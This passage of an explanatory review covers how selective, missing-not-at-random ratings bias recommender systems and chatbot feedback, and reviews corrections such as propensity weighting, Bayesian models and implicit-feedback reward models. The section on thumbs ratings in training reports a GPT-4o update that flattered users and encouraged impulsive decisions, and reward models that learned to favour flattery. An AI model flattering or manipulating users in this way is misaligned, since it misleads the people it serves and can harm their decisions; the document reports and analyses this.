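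They then compared two sets of predictions that were correct except that one gave five stars to some one-star films and the other gave five stars to some four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but the errors calculated from the visible ratings were 0.011 and 0.173, so a developer relying on them would have chosen the worse predictions. Weighting the visible ratings with the correct propensities recovered the true errors.

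For real data the researchers had to estimate the propensities, and did so differently for two datasets. For the LaunchCast songs they used Bayes' rule:

P(a = 1 | y* = v) = P(y* = v | a = 1) × P(a = 1) / P(y* = v)

We can estimate both factors in the numerator from the volunteered ratings. The denominator is the share of all opinions, including unrecorded ones, that equal v, and estimating it requires random ratings. Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate it and tested on the rest.

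For the second dataset, which was new, 290 paid workers searched a simulated online shop for the coat they most wanted. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The propensities came from a logistic regression on features such as the worker's age group and the coat's colour, without using the ratings of the random coats.

| Method | Squared error, random songs | Squared error, random coats |
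|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation without weights | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Joint model of Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, MAR version | 2.166 | 1.220 |
| Joint model of Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, MNAR version | 2.175 | 1.214 |
| Matrix factorisation with weights | 0.989 | 1.093 |

Weighting almost halved the error for songs but reduced it by only 9% for coats. Only the song weights could depend on the listener's opinion, so this difference is consistent with the random ratings accounting for much of the improvement, though the datasets also differ in many other ways. The MNAR version of the joint model did no better than its MAR version on songs, but it had no random ratings to learn from. Schnabel and colleagues quote an earlier result of 1.115 for CPT-v on the same songs. CPT-v had a lower average absolute error than the weighted method (0.770 against 0.810), so the comparison does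 not show that weighting is better than joint modelling in general.

Estimated propensities can help even when they are inexact. Schnabel and colleagues show that the remaining bias is the average of δ × (1 − p / p̂), where p is the true propensity and p̂ is the estimate. If an analyst in the running example thought the rates were 3% and 8% instead of 2% and 10%, the weighted counts would be 467 and 375. The estimated share of good answers would then be 55%, which is much closer to the true 70% than the unweighted 32% is.

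*Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (Ma and Chen, 2019) estimates propensities without random ratings or features. Groups of users often rate similar groups of items, so the method fits a table of probabilities with this simple structure to the record of who rated what, and uses those probabilities as the propensities. This can capture some dependence on opinion, for example if horror fans both like horror films and rate more of them. It cannot capture that a user is more likely to rate the horror films they enjoyed than the ones that disappointed them, unless users with similar habits show the same pattern. In a simulation where users rated mostly what they liked, its propensities were less accurate than those from the method based on Bayes' rule, which had the advantage of some random ratings.

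### Google's satisfaction surveys

Google tried weighting in a working recommender. The company asks users how satisfied they were with an item they recently viewed, and about 2% respond. A neural network learns from the responses to predict every user's satisfaction with every item, and the recommender uses these predictions to rank what it shows. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues added a second output to the network that predicts whether a user will respond. The network weights each response by the inverse of its predicted response rate when learning to predict satisfaction.

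Because responses are rare, the researchers trained the response predictor on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then rescaled its predictions to match the true response rate. They also clipped the weights at the values for the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rates.

In offline tests, the new model predicted survey scores more accurately for users and items with low predicted response rates, and no less accurately for the others. In a live experiment, its recommendations reduced overall unsatisfying engagement, a measure the paper does not define. The reduction was largest among the groups of users with the lowest response rates, while the group with the highest rate had a slight increase. The experiment shows that weighting changed what users experienced as well as the model's scores.

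The response predictor uses features of the user, the item and the context, such as favourite topics, the item's popularity and the time of day. Weighting can therefore remove bias that arises because some kinds of users respond less and are also less satisfied, but it cannot remove bias among users who have the same features. Suppose 70% of such a group are satisfied, and 3% of the satisfied users and 1% of the dissatisfied users respond. Then 88% of the responses will be positive, and weighting will not change this because everyone in the group has the same predicted response rate of 2.4%.

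Christakopoulou and colleagues support their case with a chart in which response rates rise with survey scores. An unanswered survey has no score, so the chart presumably compares groups with different average scores. It is good evidence of differences between groups, which weighting can correct, but weaker evidence about who responds within a group. The offline test has the same limit because it can measure errors only for people who responded.

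### Combining weights with predictions

A doubly robust estimator uses both a propensity p̂ and a prediction m of the missing label. For the share of good answers, it is the average over all outputs of

m + a × (y − m) / p̂

For an unrated output, the estimator uses only the prediction. For a rated output, it adds the prediction's error, weighted by the inverse propensity. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are correct.

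The earlier MAR version of the 1,000 answers illustrates this. Suppose an analyst predicts the raw share of 63% for every answer but knows that users respond 10% of the time in topic A and 2% in topic B. The corrections add 7 percentage points and give the true 70%. If the analyst instead wrongly assumes a 6% response rate in both topics but correctly predicts 60% good answers in topic A and 80% in topic B, the corrections cancel out and the estimate is again 70%. The estimator is also usually less noisy than plain weighting, because the large weights multiply only the prediction errors.

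In the MNAR running example, an analyst who learns both the propensities and the predictions from the log gets 34%. The propensities by topic don't account for the user's opinion, and the predictions come from the same distorted ratings. Double robustness protects against a mistake in one of the two, but here the missing information affects both.

### Weighting clicks

Click logs need a different formula because an unclicked item may be unwanted or unseen. In *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019) assume that users click an item exactly when they see it and find it relevant. If θ is the probability that a user sees an item, their method gives each click a weight of 1/θ as a positive label and 1 − 1/θ as a negative label, and gives each missing click a weight of 1 as a negative label.

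Counting each click as a negative number of negative labels gives the right totals on average. Suppose 100 users each have a 20% chance of seeing a song that 30 of them would like and 70 would not. About 6 click. Each click counts as 5 positive labels and −4 negative ones, so the clicks give 30 positive labels. The 94 users who didn't click add 94 negative labels, and the clicks subtract 24, leaving 70.

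As with ratings, the propensities are hard to estimate. Saito and colleagues estimate an item's propensity θ by dividing its clicks by those of the most popular item and raising the result to a power η, which they set to 0.5. If 40% of users click the top song and 10% click another, the estimated propensities are 1 and 0.5, so the estimated shares of users who like the two songs are 40% and 20%. With η = 1 both estimates would be 40%, and with η = 0 they would be 40% and 10%. The clicks alone can't show which η is right.

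On the random LaunchCast ratings, with four or more stars counted as relevant, the method scored 20.4% higher than exposure matrix factorisation (ExpoMF) on a measure of how well it ranked the top five songs. The gain was smaller for less popular songs, and ExpoMF did better when only the first recommendation counted. The researchers suspect that their crude propensities, which were based on popularity, were the cause. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) also calculates its weights from item popularity, and it describes doubly robust methods as mainly a tool for explicit ratings.

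### Causes of rating that nobody recorded

Recent research has focused on hidden causes that affect both whether people rate an item and what they think of it. Li (2026), in *PUID*, gives a user's salary as an example. Suppose half of a shop's customers have high salaries. They like 80% of its coats and rate 20% of all its coats, whether or not they like them, while the other customers like 40% and rate 5%. The true share of liked coats is 60%, but 72% of the ratings are positive. A shop that knew its customers' salaries could correct this by weighting, but one that didn't would give every rating the same weight. Li restates a theorem that both weighting and doubly robust estimators stay biased in such cases, even if they perfectly estimate everything that the observed features can reveal.

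One response is to assume a limit on how much the hidden cause matters. The Robust Deconfounder, which Li builds on, assumes that the true weight of a rating lies between

1 + (1/p̂ − 1) / Γ and 1 + (1/p̂ − 1) × Γ

where Γ is a number of at least 1 that the analyst chooses. It then trains the recommender to do as well as possible under the worst weights in this range. In the running example, p̂ is 4.4%. With Γ = 2.5 the weights can be anywhere from about 10 to 55, and if the weighted ratings must add up to 1,000, the share of good answers is between 14% and 71%. With Γ = 2 the range is 17% to 62%, which excludes the true 70%. The log doesn't show which value of Γ is large enough.

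Li's method sets a separate limit on the influence of hidden causes for each user-item pair, because a single limit is too loose for users with full profiles and too tight for users with sparse ones. It assumes that hidden causes matter little where the observed features already predict well whether a user interacts with an item. The method does not use random ratings in training, and Li reports that it outperforms earlier methods on three real datasets.

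The assumption looks risky when responses are rare. In the running example, knowing whether each user was satisfied would reduce the uncertainty about who responds, measured by entropy, by only 8%. Ignoring this weak dependence still moves the estimate from 70% to 32%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems*, return to joint modelling. They give each user-item pair one score for liking and one for responding. The random parts of the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, as in Heckman's two equations, but the scores depend on the features through more flexible functions. For yes-or-no labels, the probabilities have no exact formula, so the method estimates them by random sampling. They report that it works on simulated data and three real datasets, and present it as a way to avoid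 bias without collecting costly ratings of randomly chosen items.

That holds only if the bell curve is right and the data are enough to determine ρ. In the running example without features, the model has three unknowns (the average of each score and ρ), but the log supplies only two counts. Every value of ρ between −1 and 1 fits exactly and implies a different share of good answers. Features can narrow this down, but the model uses the same ones for both scores and does not require a variable that affects only whether people respond. So it relies heavily on the shape of the curve, as Heckman's method does when it lacks such a variable.

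### What random test sets can measure

Most recommendation datasets have no random ratings, as *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) points out. Their test sets are samples of the same selective interactions that the systems learn from. Exceptions include the LaunchCast data, with 54,000 random ratings from 2006, and the coat data, with 4,640. A newer dataset, KuaiRec, contains 12.5 million interactions between about 7,100 users and 10,700 videos. Its test set covers 3,327 videos for which the data are almost complete, so researchers rank only those videos. Because they are not a random sample of the catalogue, good results on them may not carry over to the other videos.

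KuaiRec also addresses a narrower question than the song ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) counts a KuaiRec video as a positive example if the user watched it at least twice. Showing users every video removes the bias from what the system chose to show them, but repeat viewing does not show who would have volunteered a rating. The paper also uses KuaiRec as a benchmark to test whether a language model's judgements can stand in for unbiased feedback where fully exposed data do not exist.

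## Ratings and silence in conversations with language models

Recommender system researchers can check their corrections for missing ratings against ratings of randomly chosen songs or coats. For chatbots, most of the evidence comes from voluntary ratings, which few users give, and from simulations of how users respond.

### How often users rate an answer

A common estimate, which Chang and colleagues repeat from an earlier paper, is that 1% to 3% of chatbot users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Published logs give very different figures, partly because some count messages and others count conversations or users.

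Meta's experimental chatbot BlenderBot 3 talked with members of the public in 2022. Early users rated about 7% of its messages, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) covers 227,637 conversations from users who agreed to share their data. These users rated 4.5% of messages, but 19% of conversations contained at least one rating and 31% of users gave at least one.

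The log of Google's coding assistant shows the same pattern. Nam and colleagues found that developers rated 0.6% of turns, but these ratings were spread across about 120 conversations, or 2% of the total. Up to a third of the 372 developers in the sample could therefore have rated something in the nine weeks. The sample excluded people who had made ten or fewer requests, who may have rated even less.

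Users respond more when a system asks them directly. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about patient populations and asks "Was this useful?" after each request. Users answered 47 times out of 354 (13%). *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports a trial of a genetics assistant in which participants were told to review every completed analysis. They submitted 96 reviews for 111 conversations (86%). Because they had joined a study, that rate is closer to a survey response rate than to what a public chatbot could get.

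| System | Messages rated | Conversations or requests rated | Users who rated | Positive share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | 0.6% | 2% | At most 32% | Not given |
| BlenderBot 3, early users | 7% | Not given | Not given | 52–57% |
| BlenderBot 3, shared data | 4.5% | 19% | 31% | 50% |
| *ClinQueryAgent* | Not given | 13% | Not given | 62% |

### Who rates, and who complains in words

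*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs rating, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to have written comments, but both associations were weak. If the system records how often each person uses it, reweighting by frequency of use can correct for the first difference.

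Of the 400 people who said how often they gave thumbs ratings, 53% said they did so about half the time or more when they used ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with a log in which 2% of conversations have a rating. The survey recruited through social media, forums for AI enthusiasts and a paid panel screened for people who had given feedback, so it reached unusually keen raters. People may also overestimate how often they rate. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that their sample does not represent ChatGPT's users.

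The survey also included 78 people who had not used any of the feedback features. Their most common reason, given by 35%, was that they did not know the features existed. The silence of users who did not know is probably weak evidence about the quality of the answers they received, unless newcomers, who are less likely to know about the buttons, also get worse answers.

Users who give feedback in words seem to be mostly dissatisfied. *WildFeedback* (2024) used a language model to search 148,715 multi-turn chats for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, or dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. About 13% of chats contained one or the other, and chats with dissatisfaction outnumbered those with satisfaction by 2.5 to 1. The developers at Google likewise wrote about seven negative prompts for each positive one. In contrast, at least half of the thumbs ratings in the table are positive,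 as are about three-quarters of those for Claude.

The difference could come from the chatbots or their users, but the incentive to complain described earlier is a plausible explanation. A thumbs-down, unlike a typed complaint, usually changes nothing in the current conversation. Searching users' messages for feedback also misses anyone who leaves after one answer, because they never send a second message. A third of conversations at Google ended this way, some because the developer had what they needed and others because the developer had given up.

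The *ClinQueryAgent* log contains a clue about its silent users, because it records whether they opened the results of their query. They did so for 24 of the 29 requests they rated positively, 9 of the 18 they rated negatively and 197 of the 307 they left unrated. If opening the results were a shadow variable, related to users' opinions but not otherwise to whether they rated, then

197/307 = (24/29) × q + (9/18) × (1 − q)

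and q, the share of unrated requests that satisfied the user, would be 43%. That is lower than the 62% among rated requests, which suggests that silent users were less happy. But the standard error is about 24 percentage points, since it depends on only 18 negative ratings. The assumption is doubtful too, because people who never opened the results had less to judge and perhaps less reason to answer the question.

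### Five models of the same ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan tried to estimate the quality of a chatbot's answers from ratings alone. They used the simulation described earlier, in which topic weighting failed, mainly to test five Bayesian models. They took 5,000 prompts with four answers each and kept the 10,232 answers whose prompts fitted one of 18 topics. For each topic, they drew a random response rate between 2% and 12% for good answers, then multiplied it by a random factor between 1 and 10 to get the rate for bad answers. The simulated users rated about 17% of answers.

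A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is plausible before anyone looks at the data, and updates it with the data. It produces an estimate and a 95% interval, a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model. The five models differ mainly in their assumptions about response rates. Four of them estimate quality separately for each topic and average the results, weighted by topic size. These four also use information from the other topics when estimating quality for topics with few ratings.

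| Method | What it assumes about response rates | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | Same for all answers | 26% | – |
| Weighting by topic | Differ between topics only | 38% | – |
| Basic | Differ between topics only | 36% | 33–40% |
| Enhanced | Differ between good and bad answers, in the same way in every topic | 85% | 83–86% |
| Hierarchical-Sentiment | Differ by topic and quality, with vague priors | 30% | 14–53% |
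| Hierarchical-Informed | Differ by topic and quality, with informative priors | 55% | 38–72% |
| Corrected-Global | Differ between good and bad answers, with no topics | 37% | 19–59% |
| True share | – | 62.5% | – |

Basic is off by 26 points because it assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users in a topic are equally likely to rate. Its interval is narrow because there are many ratings, and it doesn't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

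Enhanced allows for angry users but assumes that they are angrier by the same factor in every topic. With 18 topics, it has 20 unknowns (each topic's share of good answers and two response rates) and 36 counts, so the data can identify it. But the simulated factor varies between topics, and the model wrongly attributes this variation to differences in quality. The assumption of common response rates, which made the running example solvable in an earlier section, here produces an estimate 22 points too high, with an interval only 3 points wide.

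Hierarchical-Sentiment drops that restriction and again has two counts for three unknowns in each topic, so its estimate depends heavily on its vague priors. Hierarchical-Informed has the same structure, but its priors include a rough idea of how users behave. The response rate for good answers is assumed to be around 7%, most likely between 4% and 11%, and the response ratio κ around 2.5, most likely between 1.4 and 4.6. Morandi and Viswanathan kept the prior on quality vague, since an informative one would build the answer into the model.

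They then repeated the simulation 50 times with new random response rates. The 95% interval from Hierarchical-Informed contained the true share in all 50 runs, and the interval from Basic in none. The Hierarchical-Informed intervals were typically 40 points wide, which makes them more likely to contain the true share. The estimates were typically off by 5 points and were too low in 45 of the 50 runs.

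All 50 runs drew response rates from the same distributions, which the priors fitted well. The average simulated response rate for good answers was 7%, exactly the centre of the prior, and the typical simulated κ was about 3.2, close to the prior's 2.5. The repetitions therefore test the model's performance under chance variation, but not when its priors are wrong.

A second experiment gives some idea of that. Morandi and Viswanathan varied the largest value that κ could take.

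| Largest κ in the simulation | Error of raw average | Error of topic weighting | Error of Hierarchical-Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (quality has no effect) | 2.5 points | 0.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 36 points | 25 points | 8 points |
| 30 | 43 points | 31 points | 13 points |

When quality has no effect on who responds, the informed model does worse than the raw average, because its prior is that dissatisfied users respond more. Its error is smallest when κ can be at most 3. It never does very badly, but the experiment only tested it with priors that were not very far from the truth. The experiment also did not include values of κ below 1, such as the estimate of 0.05 for eBay.

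Predictive fit barely helped to identify which model was wrong. Morandi and Viswanathan compared four of the models by leaving out one topic's counts at a time and checking how well each model predicted them. Hierarchical-Informed scored −133.6, Basic −134.7 and Hierarchical-Sentiment −135.1, where higher is better. The first two scores differ by less than the standard error, although the models estimate that 55% and 36% of answers are good, respectively. Only Enhanced fitted clearly worse, at −220.9, yet its estimate was closer to the truth than those of Basic and Hierarchical-Sentiment. The researchers therefore advise against choosing a correction by its predictive fit.

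### Where the priors would come from

The informed model is useful to a company only if the company can find suitable priors. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating them from the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, assuming about half of all answers are good. The company would set the response rate for good answers to twice the rate of thumbs-up, and κ to the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up.

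This shortcut centres the priors on 50% good answers whatever the log contains. In the running example, 1.4% of answers get a thumbs-up and 3.0% a thumbs-down, so the shortcut gives a response rate of 2.8% and a κ of 2.1. Those values imply that half the answers are good, but the true share is 70%. The priors allow for some error, since moving κ by up to one standard deviation in either direction gives an implied share between 35% and 65%.

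Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the shortcut is safe because the true share for any commercial product should lie between 30% and 70%. But their main example of a real system is a chatbot outside that range, whose ratings suggested that 34% of answers were good when the "recovered true quality" was 83%. These figures come from a disclosure that Morandi co-wrote in 2025, and the word "recovered" suggests that the 83% is an estimate. The disclosure's core method is the Basic model, which missed the true value in all 50 simulated runs.

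The default κ of 2.5 may not be typical either. Under the shortcut, it corresponds to a log with 2.5 thumbs-down for each thumbs-up. BlenderBot 3 received between 0.75 and 1 thumbs-down for each thumbs-up, *ClinQueryAgent* 0.6 and Claude about 0.3. An operator could still use the default κ with such logs, but would need a reason to believe it applied.

The simulation also differs from real use in other ways. It uses GPT-4's scores in place of users' opinions, and another language model may judge an answer differently from the person who asked. It ignores half of the traffic, which a company could not do. Its 17% response rate is far higher than the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers give for real chatbots. They recommend checking the estimate against a small set of answers that people have labelled. Those labels would also show whether the priors were right, which cannot be determined from the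 ratings.

### What a copied answer reveals

Some users never press a rating button but do copy or share answers. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this behaviour to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. Developers use these predictions in reinforcement learning to make a chatbot more likely to produce answers that score well.

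The method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act. This gives four groups of users, and only the group that meets both conditions gives observable feedback.

| | Inclined to copy | Not inclined to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copies it | Leaves no trace |
| Dislikes the answer | Leaves no trace | Leaves no trace |

Wang and colleagues illustrate the groups with two kinds of conversation. People who ask a factual question often copy a good answer into their notes, so when they don't, that is some evidence that the answer was bad. People who are just chatting rarely copy anything, so not copying is little evidence of a bad answer.

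Let p be the probability that the user likes an answer and t the probability that they are inclined to copy it. If they have not copied it, the probability that they like it is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose users like 70% of answers, both to factual questions and in chat, and never copy an answer they dislike. If they copy 60% of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the chat answers they like, a reward model that treats every uncopied answer as disliked would be wrong about 48% of uncopied factual answers and 69% of uncopied chat answers.

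ImplicitRM trains one small neural network to predict p and another to predict t, both from the text of the prompt and the answer. It uses their current predictions to divide each uncopied answer among the three groups that leave no trace, then trains the networks on this division and repeats. The method closely resembles exposure matrix factorisation, but it models whether the user is inclined to copy instead of whether the user has seen the item.

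The derivation assumes that, given the text, liking an answer is unrelated to being inclined to copy it. This assumption does little harm, because someone who dislikes an answer won't copy it whatever their inclination, so t can be read as the inclination of people who like it. The serious problem is separating t from p, the probability that a user likes the answer. If users copy an answer 7% of the time, it may be that 70% like it and 10% of those copy it, or that 10% like it and 70% of those copy it. The training formulas treat the two networks identically, so exchanging p and t would not change how well the model fits the log. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimated group probabilities are correct, but it is impossible to confirm that from the copies alone.

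They tested the method on three datasets with a score for every answer, simulating the copies and hiding the scores. They measured performance by R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain.

| Dataset and the score used as the user's opinion | Uncopied answers treated as disliked | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
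| UltraFeedback, overall score from GPT-4 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, severity of harm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did best on this measure in every dataset, although one rival had a smaller average absolute error in the first two. ImplicitRM's lead over the simplest method was largest when users copied few of the answers they liked. The researchers also used the reward models to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. On one set of harmful prompts, another language model judged 84% of a seven-billion-parameter model's responses safe with the simplest reward model, 91% with the best rival and 93% with ImplicitRM.

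The simulation probably left out the difficulty that motivates the method. It gave users who liked an answer a higher chance of acting than users who disliked it, but this difference cannot appear in the data because users who disliked an answer never copied it. The researchers then apparently hid copies of liked answers at random until a chosen share remained. If so, users were equally likely to copy any answer they liked, and the test included nothing like the contrast between factual questions and chat.

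Real users also copy answers for other reasons. A developer may copy code to test whether it works, so copying it shows only that the code looked promising. Wang and colleagues mention accidental clicks as a limitation and leave them for future work.

### Mouse and gaze traces

Mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze could provide data on people who never rate or copy anything. Chang and colleagues reported their gain in accuracy for predicting which of two answers a worker preferred, but in ordinary chat a user sees only one answer.

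The closest test had 248 cases in which workers saw one answer at a time and said whether they preferred it to the previous one. A model that read only the text was right 52% of the time, which is about chance. Models that used the traces reached 63%. The standard errors are about 7 and 3 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The accuracy may also be somewhat too high because the answers held back for testing had influenced the choice of measurements. The researchers trained a model on all the data and kept the 50 most useful measurements, then tested by repeatedly holding back part of the same data. In the comparisons of two answers, a model with every measurement was right 61% of the time, and a model with the selected ones was right 64% of the time.

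Mouse movements helped more than gaze, mainly because people have to scroll through long answers. For short answers, mouse and eye movements were only weakly related. Reading habits also varied a great deal. Some people read steadily to the end, others jumped back, and some barely read at all, so the same trace may indicate approval in one person and confusion in another.

A company could use such a weak signal to estimate overall satisfaction, but the estimate would magnify any error in the signal. Suppose a model labels as liked 63% of the answers users like and 37% of those they dislike. If users like 70% of answers, the model will label about 55% as liked, and the company can work backwards from 55% to 70%. Because 63% and 37% differ by only 26 points, an error of 3 points in the 55% moves the estimate by more than 11 points.

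Working backwards also requires the rates to be the same for silent users as for the people whose data trained the model. In the study, everyone was paid, had to spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation and had to rate each answer before asking the next question. People who know they must give a rating may read more carefully, and some of their mouse movements lead to the rating buttons. The researchers tried to exclude the time workers spent rating or typing from some measurements. To test whether the model works for people who do not usually rate, someone would have to collect traces during ordinary use and then ask a random sample of users for their opinions.

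### When thumbs ratings entered training

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

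OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, during reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

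Before release, the update generally did well on automated evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, ratings and usage data suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over such problems even when user metrics look good.

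This episode does not show that selective feedback caused the sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no data on who rated responses or what the silent users thought. The ratings may have accurately represented everyone's opinions, if most users enjoyed being agreed with.

Suppose users like 70% of a chatbot's candid answers, and rate 2% of the answers they like and 10% of those they dislike. Then 32% of the ratings are positive, as in the running example. Suppose users also like 70% of its flattering answers, but flattery makes satisfied users twice as likely to press thumbs-up. Then 48% of the ratings are positive, so training on ratings would favour flattery even though users like it no better. Suppose instead that everyone rates, and that users like 80% of the flattering answers and 70% of the candid ones. Training would again favour flattery, but there would be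 no selection in the ratings. A survey of randomly chosen users could distinguish the two cases. In the second, the company would still have to decide whether an answer that people like is good for them.

*Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a message to a partner. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average in conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this, and in those where users had apparently come to believe something false. It was much lower when users had apparently adopted Claude's value judgments or acted on its scripts, probably because these users often expressed regret. But regret that comes after a conversation has ended would rarely lead to a rating. According to the paper, the mix of people who rate may also have changed. As models make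 fewer basic mistakes, fewer people have a reason to complain, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings.

Developers have since published more specific reasons to be careful with thumbs ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes training a chatbot used for role-play and image generation, among other things. Its developers built a model to predict thumbs-up ratings, and the model's scores largely agreed with those of their main reward model. They still judged it unsuitable as a direct training target, for three reasons.

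Users often gave no rating to an early clarifying question, then rated the final answer it had made possible, so the model favoured long answers over useful questions. Many users also rated at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the model learned to reward flattery. Finally, the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, and the model could score well by recognising the use without assessing the quality of the answer. In all three cases, the chance of a rating depends on something other than the user's opinion of the answer. Only the last is easy to correct by reweighting, since the system can usually identify the use. The developers now use predicted ratings only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers.

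*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) instead trains on heart reactions. These are rare, but the paper uses them because they are numerous enough at scale, easy to interpret and correlated with longer-term measures such as whether users keep coming back. That correlation is useful because it extends beyond the moment of rating, but it covers only the people who react. A missing heart remains ambiguous, since a user may dislike the answer, find it merely adequate or never use hearts at all.

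## Selective responses when the system keeps learning

When a company trains its chatbot on thumbs ratings, users rate the new version's answers, and those ratings train the version after that. Recommenders work the same way, except that what a recommender has learned also determines which items users can rate. Because the system selects what to show and users then choose which of those items to label, an error in one round affects the data for the next.

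### The loop as a Markov chain

Nasraoui and Shafto describe this loop with iterated learning, a framework from research on how languages evolve. Each speaker learns a language from the previous speaker's sentences, then produces the sentences that the next speaker learns from. The sequence of languages is a Markov chain, meaning that each language depends only on the one before it. The psychologists Griffiths and Kalish showed that if every speaker learns by Bayes' rule, and what people talk about does not depend on their language, the chain converges to the learners' prior regardless of the first speaker's language.

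For a recommender, the state is the current hypothesis h. The probability of moving from one hypothesis to the next is

p(hₙ₊₁ | hₙ) = Σ p(hₙ₊₁ | x, y) × p(y | x, hₙ) × p(x | hₙ)

where the sum runs over all items x and labels y. Reading from the right, the hypothesis determines which item appears, the item gets a label, and the label changes the hypothesis. In the language model the last factor does not depend on h. Nasraoui and Shafto replace it with a mixture of filtered and random display:

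p(x | h) = (1 − ε) p_seen(x | h) + ε p_random(x)

Here ε is the share of items that the system shows at random. The filtered part favours items that the system expects the user to like:

p_seen(x | h) = p(y = 1 | x, h) / Σ p(y = 1 | x′, h)

with the sum over all available items x′. If a catalogue has three films with predicted chances of 90%, 60% and 10%, the filter shows them 56%, 38% and 6% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the third film's share rises to 9%.

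Nasraoui and Shafto conclude that the chain converges to a mixture of the prior and the bias that filtering adds. Their formula is exact for a single round that starts from the prior, but later rounds start from a distorted distribution, so the long-run result need not be that mixture. The formula also assumes that each label is drawn from the system's own hypothesis. That assumption suits speakers, who use the language they have learned, but a recommender's labels come from a user. The update rule given earlier, which includes a factor for the choice to respond, fixes this by drawing labels from the target hypothesis h*.

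### Two blind spots

A filter can find out that a film it recommended was a bad choice. It cannot find out that a film it never shows would have been a good one. Nasraoui and Shafto compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and define two sets of items that the loop tends to miss. For a threshold δ,

human blind spot = {x : p_seen(x | h) ≤ δ}

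algorithm blind spot = {x : p(a = 1 | y*, x, h*) ≤ δ}

The human blind spot contains the items the user is unlikely to see, and the algorithm blind spot contains those for which the system is unlikely to receive a label. Each blind spot's prevalence is its share of all items. In the running example, users respond to 2% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. With a threshold of δ = 5%, all 700 good answers are in the algorithm blind spot and none of the bad ones are, so its prevalence is 70%. The company can't calculate this from its log.

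Nasraoui and Shafto describe the algorithm blind spot as the items that are unlikely to be both seen and labeled, but their formula covers only the label. The chance of both is the probability that the item is shown times the probability that the user labels it once shown, which can be very small. Suppose a music service has 1,000 songs, picks one at random in 10% of rounds, and in the other rounds never shows a certain song the user would love. That song appears in one round out of 10,000. If the user rates 2% of the songs they like, the service will need 500,000 rounds on average to get the label that would correct its mistake.

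### Simulating the loop

Sun and colleagues simulated the loop with artificial data, drawing 1,000 good items and 1,000 bad ones from two bell-shaped distributions in a plane, centred four standard deviations apart. The learner was a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the centre, spread and frequency of each class, treats the features as independent, and labels each item with the more probable class. It usually started with 100 labelled items from each class. In each of 200 rounds, it showed one item, the simulated user labelled it or stayed silent, and the learner updated. They repeated each setting 40 times.

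The experiment compared three ways of choosing the item. Filtered display favoured items with a high predicted chance of being good and chose none at random (ε = 0). Active learning favoured items whose class the learner was least sure of, and random display ignored the predictions. The outcome was the boundary shift, the change in how many test items the learner predicted to be good. The table gives this change as an effect size, divided by a standard deviation. A positive number means that the learner ended up predicting fewer good items.

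| Probability of response | Expected labels in 200 rounds | Filtered display | Active learning | Random display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.09 | 0.24 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 2 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.08 |

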